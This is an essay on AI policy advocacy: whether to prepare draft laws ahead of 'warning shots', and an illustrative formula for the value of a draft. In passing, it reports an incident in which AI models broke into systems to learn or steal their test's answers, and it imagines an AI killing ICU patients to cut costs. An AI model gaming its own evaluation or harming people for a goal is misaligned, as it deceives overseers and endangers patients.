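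Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, argues in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* that the effect of a warning shot depends mostly on the thinking people have done beforehand. She compares this preparation to setting up dominoes. When she first saw a computer hold a conversation, she grasped what it meant at once because she had spent years thinking about what such an ability would lead to.

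Elmore imagines an AI that kills several thousand intensive care patients because it concludes that this would minimise costs and suffering. Hospitals would first report power cuts or faulty updates. By the time investigators found the real cause, much of the public would have lost interest, and others might be debating whether doctors should have kept those patients alive. She also thinks it is callous to hope for such events.

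Even the July break-in, which got attention quickly, was interpreted in competing ways. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) reported that the models had intended to steal the answers to their test. In August, METR's investigation found that their main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI scored the test. An article in Lawfare treated OpenAI's response as "criti-hype", a warning about AI's dangers that also advertises its power.

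These are good reasons not to rely on warning shots, and many people who want to prepare for them agree. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, suggests that if people respond wisely to an AI disaster, it will probably be because they had already begun to worry. The objection is therefore stronger against only drafting proposals than against preparing more broadly. Advocates also need to explain the danger before a disaster, and be careful about what they say caused it in the first days afterwards. A draft can be useful even without a warning shot, since elections and expiring laws also open policy windows.

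### Is drafting the bottleneck?

Some advocates think the real shortage is of political will rather than proposals. They argue that companies and governments already have a long list of cheap safety measures and leave many of them undone because too few decision-makers believe in the danger. A minister who has never heard how people could lose control of an AI system will not look for a bill to prevent it. The failure of the Senate talks in September 2026 supports this view, since Congress had plenty of proposals by then.

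A related complaint is that nobody presents the existing proposals to lawmakers. gabsherm names several organisations that have produced testimony and draft frameworks, but says the "positioning is what is missing." Industry has far more people to do this work, with more than 3,500 registered federal lobbyists on AI by gabsherm's count. Senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, according to the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory. Of these, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics.

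Both complaints are probably right about where many organisations should spend their next dollar. If several good papers on a measure already exist, hiring someone to take one of them to legislators would be worth more than writing another. One meeting rarely changes an official's mind, so that person would need to keep going back.

But drafting and advocacy are hard to separate. Legislators who accept that there is a danger will ask what to do about it, and their staff will ask which agency should be in charge. An advocate without answers may not get a second meeting. If Cairney is right that policymakers avoid problems nobody can solve, a workable draft can also create some of the missing political will.

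The argument about political will is weakest when it depends on interest staying at its present level. Republican attorneys general were not demanding records from OpenAI in 2024, but they have done so since. When interest rises this quickly, advocates can arrange meetings within days, but they can't design a good inspection system in that time.

### Drafts that age and opponents who read them

AI changes so quickly that a draft can be out of date before anyone uses it. Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that the causes are political as well as technical. Governments keep discovering that AI matters more than they had thought, or for a different reason. An issue that officials had settled as a matter of consumer protection then becomes one of economic strategy or national security. Heads of government take over from technical advisers and have little reason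 to keep a deal that reflects other people's priorities. He cites the EU's AI Act, which nearly failed once its subject became politically important.

Leicht judged the AI policy window of 2022 to 2024 too small for advocates' ambitions, and he expects international rules to come from hurried talks about particular harms. He still sees value in preparing narrow proposals for those talks, written in the language of the policy field they concern, so that leaders at a 2 a.m. crisis meeting can take one part without accepting the rest. He concedes that such proposals will look less impressive on paper, and that many people will complain that the proposals omit the danger they fear most.

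*Radical Optionality* proposes preparing the government instead of the rules. Governments would build strong regulators and give them flexible powers and the information they need to respond to unforeseen dangers. This approach should stay useful longer than a fixed number in a statute, because an agency could change which models a law covers without waiting for Congress.

The drawback, as with the SAFE Act, is that flexible powers work well only if the people who hold them use them well. A sensible division is for the law to set the duties that should not change, such as reporting an escaped agent, and for the agency to set the technical limits.

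Publishing a draft early also gives opponents time to recruit allies, look for weaknesses and prepare their own proposal. But the AI industry can organise quickly without that notice, so it gains less from an early look than a scattered group of small firms would. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 companies and other organisations within a week of OpenAI's disclosure. The alliance promised to develop open security tools, because Hugging Face had been unable to use OpenAI's or Anthropic's models to defend itself and had turned to Chinese ones. Platformer regarded this mostly as lobbying against limits on open models.

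Secrecy also has drawbacks, because it rules out softening up and hides a draft's faults from its authors. Advocates could publish the design and the arguments early but keep private the list of possible sponsors and the concessions they would accept. They should still assume any text will become public, as Anthropic's confidential draft did.

### A rough estimate of the gain

Nobody has measured how much a prepared AI proposal raises the chance of a law, so the numbers below are invented. They can still show which assumptions matter most. The estimate needs three of them:

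- *p* is the chance that a suitable window opens in any given year.
- *d* is the share of its usefulness that a draft keeps from one year to the next.
- *g* is the amount by which a fresh draft raises the chance of adoption once a window opens, compared with what other people's drafts would have achieved.

For example, if a measure had a 15 percent chance of adoption with others' drafts and a 25 percent chance with the new one, *g* would be 0.10.

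Suppose that only the first window counts, and that it could open in the first year, while the draft is fresh. The first year then contributes *p* × *g*. For the first window to open in the second year, the first year must have passed without one, which has a probability of 1 − *p*. By then the draft has kept only *d* of its usefulness, so the second year contributes (1 − *p*) × *p* × *d* × *g*. Each further year multiplies the previous contribution by (1 − *p*)*d*. Adding them all up gives

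expected rise = *g* × *p* / (1 − (1 − *p*)*d*).

| Assumption | *p* | *d* | *g* | Expected rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.056 |
| The draft ages faster | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.033 |
| Rivals have good drafts too | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.03 | 0.017 |
| The authors keep the draft up to date | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.083 |
| Windows open more often | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.083 |

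In the starting case, where nobody updates the draft, it raises the chance of adoption by about 5.6 percentage points. Nearly three-quarters of that gain comes in the first three years, which contribute 2.0, 1.3 and 0.8 points. Updating the draft so that it keeps 95 percent of its usefulness each year, instead of 80 percent, adds 2.7 points and may well take less work than writing a second proposal.

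The result is proportional to *g*, so advocates should pay most attention to what would happen without them. Congress already has three serious bills to regulate frontier AI, and a fourth general bill would probably add little. An advocate could expect a larger *g* from drafting a narrow measure that many people favour but nobody has turned into legal text, or from drafting bills for a state legislature with few staff to write its own.

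A small rise in the chance of a law passing can still be worth paying for. If the draft cost $300,000 to write and promote, each additional law would cost $5.4 million in the starting case and $18 million if there were good rival drafts. Whether either amount is worth spending depends on how much good the law would do, which the formula doesn't cover.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts only whether a bill passes, so it leaves out a draft's effect on what the law contains. The Justice Department's old surveillance proposals had a *g* close to zero after the September 11 attacks, yet they determined some of the PATRIOT Act's most important powers. Many politicians now expect to pass something on AI, so the main benefit of preparing may be better content.

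The formula also omits the benefit of passing a law sooner. If a law would have passed in 2029 anyway and a draft brings it forward to 2027, the calculated gain is zero, even though two years is a long time in AI development.

The calculation also leaves out later windows. A failed bill can come back, as SB 1047 did in a lighter form, SB 53. If at most one window opens each year and a draft can help in each, the total rise can't exceed *g* × *p* / (1 − *d*). This limit is 0.10 in the starting case, so counting only the first window could miss almost half of the gain.

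Other omissions make the estimate too generous. It treats the opening of a window and the ageing of a draft as independent, but the same event can cause both. For example, a sudden jump in what AI can do may alarm Congress and make last year's definitions useless. The formula also sets no limit on the wait. If only the first five years count, because AI or the government will have changed too much after that, the starting-case estimate falls from 0.056 to 0.050.

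The formula's most serious omission is the harm a bad law could do. It counts every adoption as a success, but Romano argued that a crisis had helped poorly supported proposals pass in Sarbanes-Oxley. If an AI law had a one-in-four chance of doing as much harm as a good one would do good, the expected benefit would be halved, and the starting case would be worth no more than a 2.8-point rise in the chance of a law that is certain to be good. Advocates can reduce the risk of harm before a window opens by asking critics to look for ways the rule could backfire.
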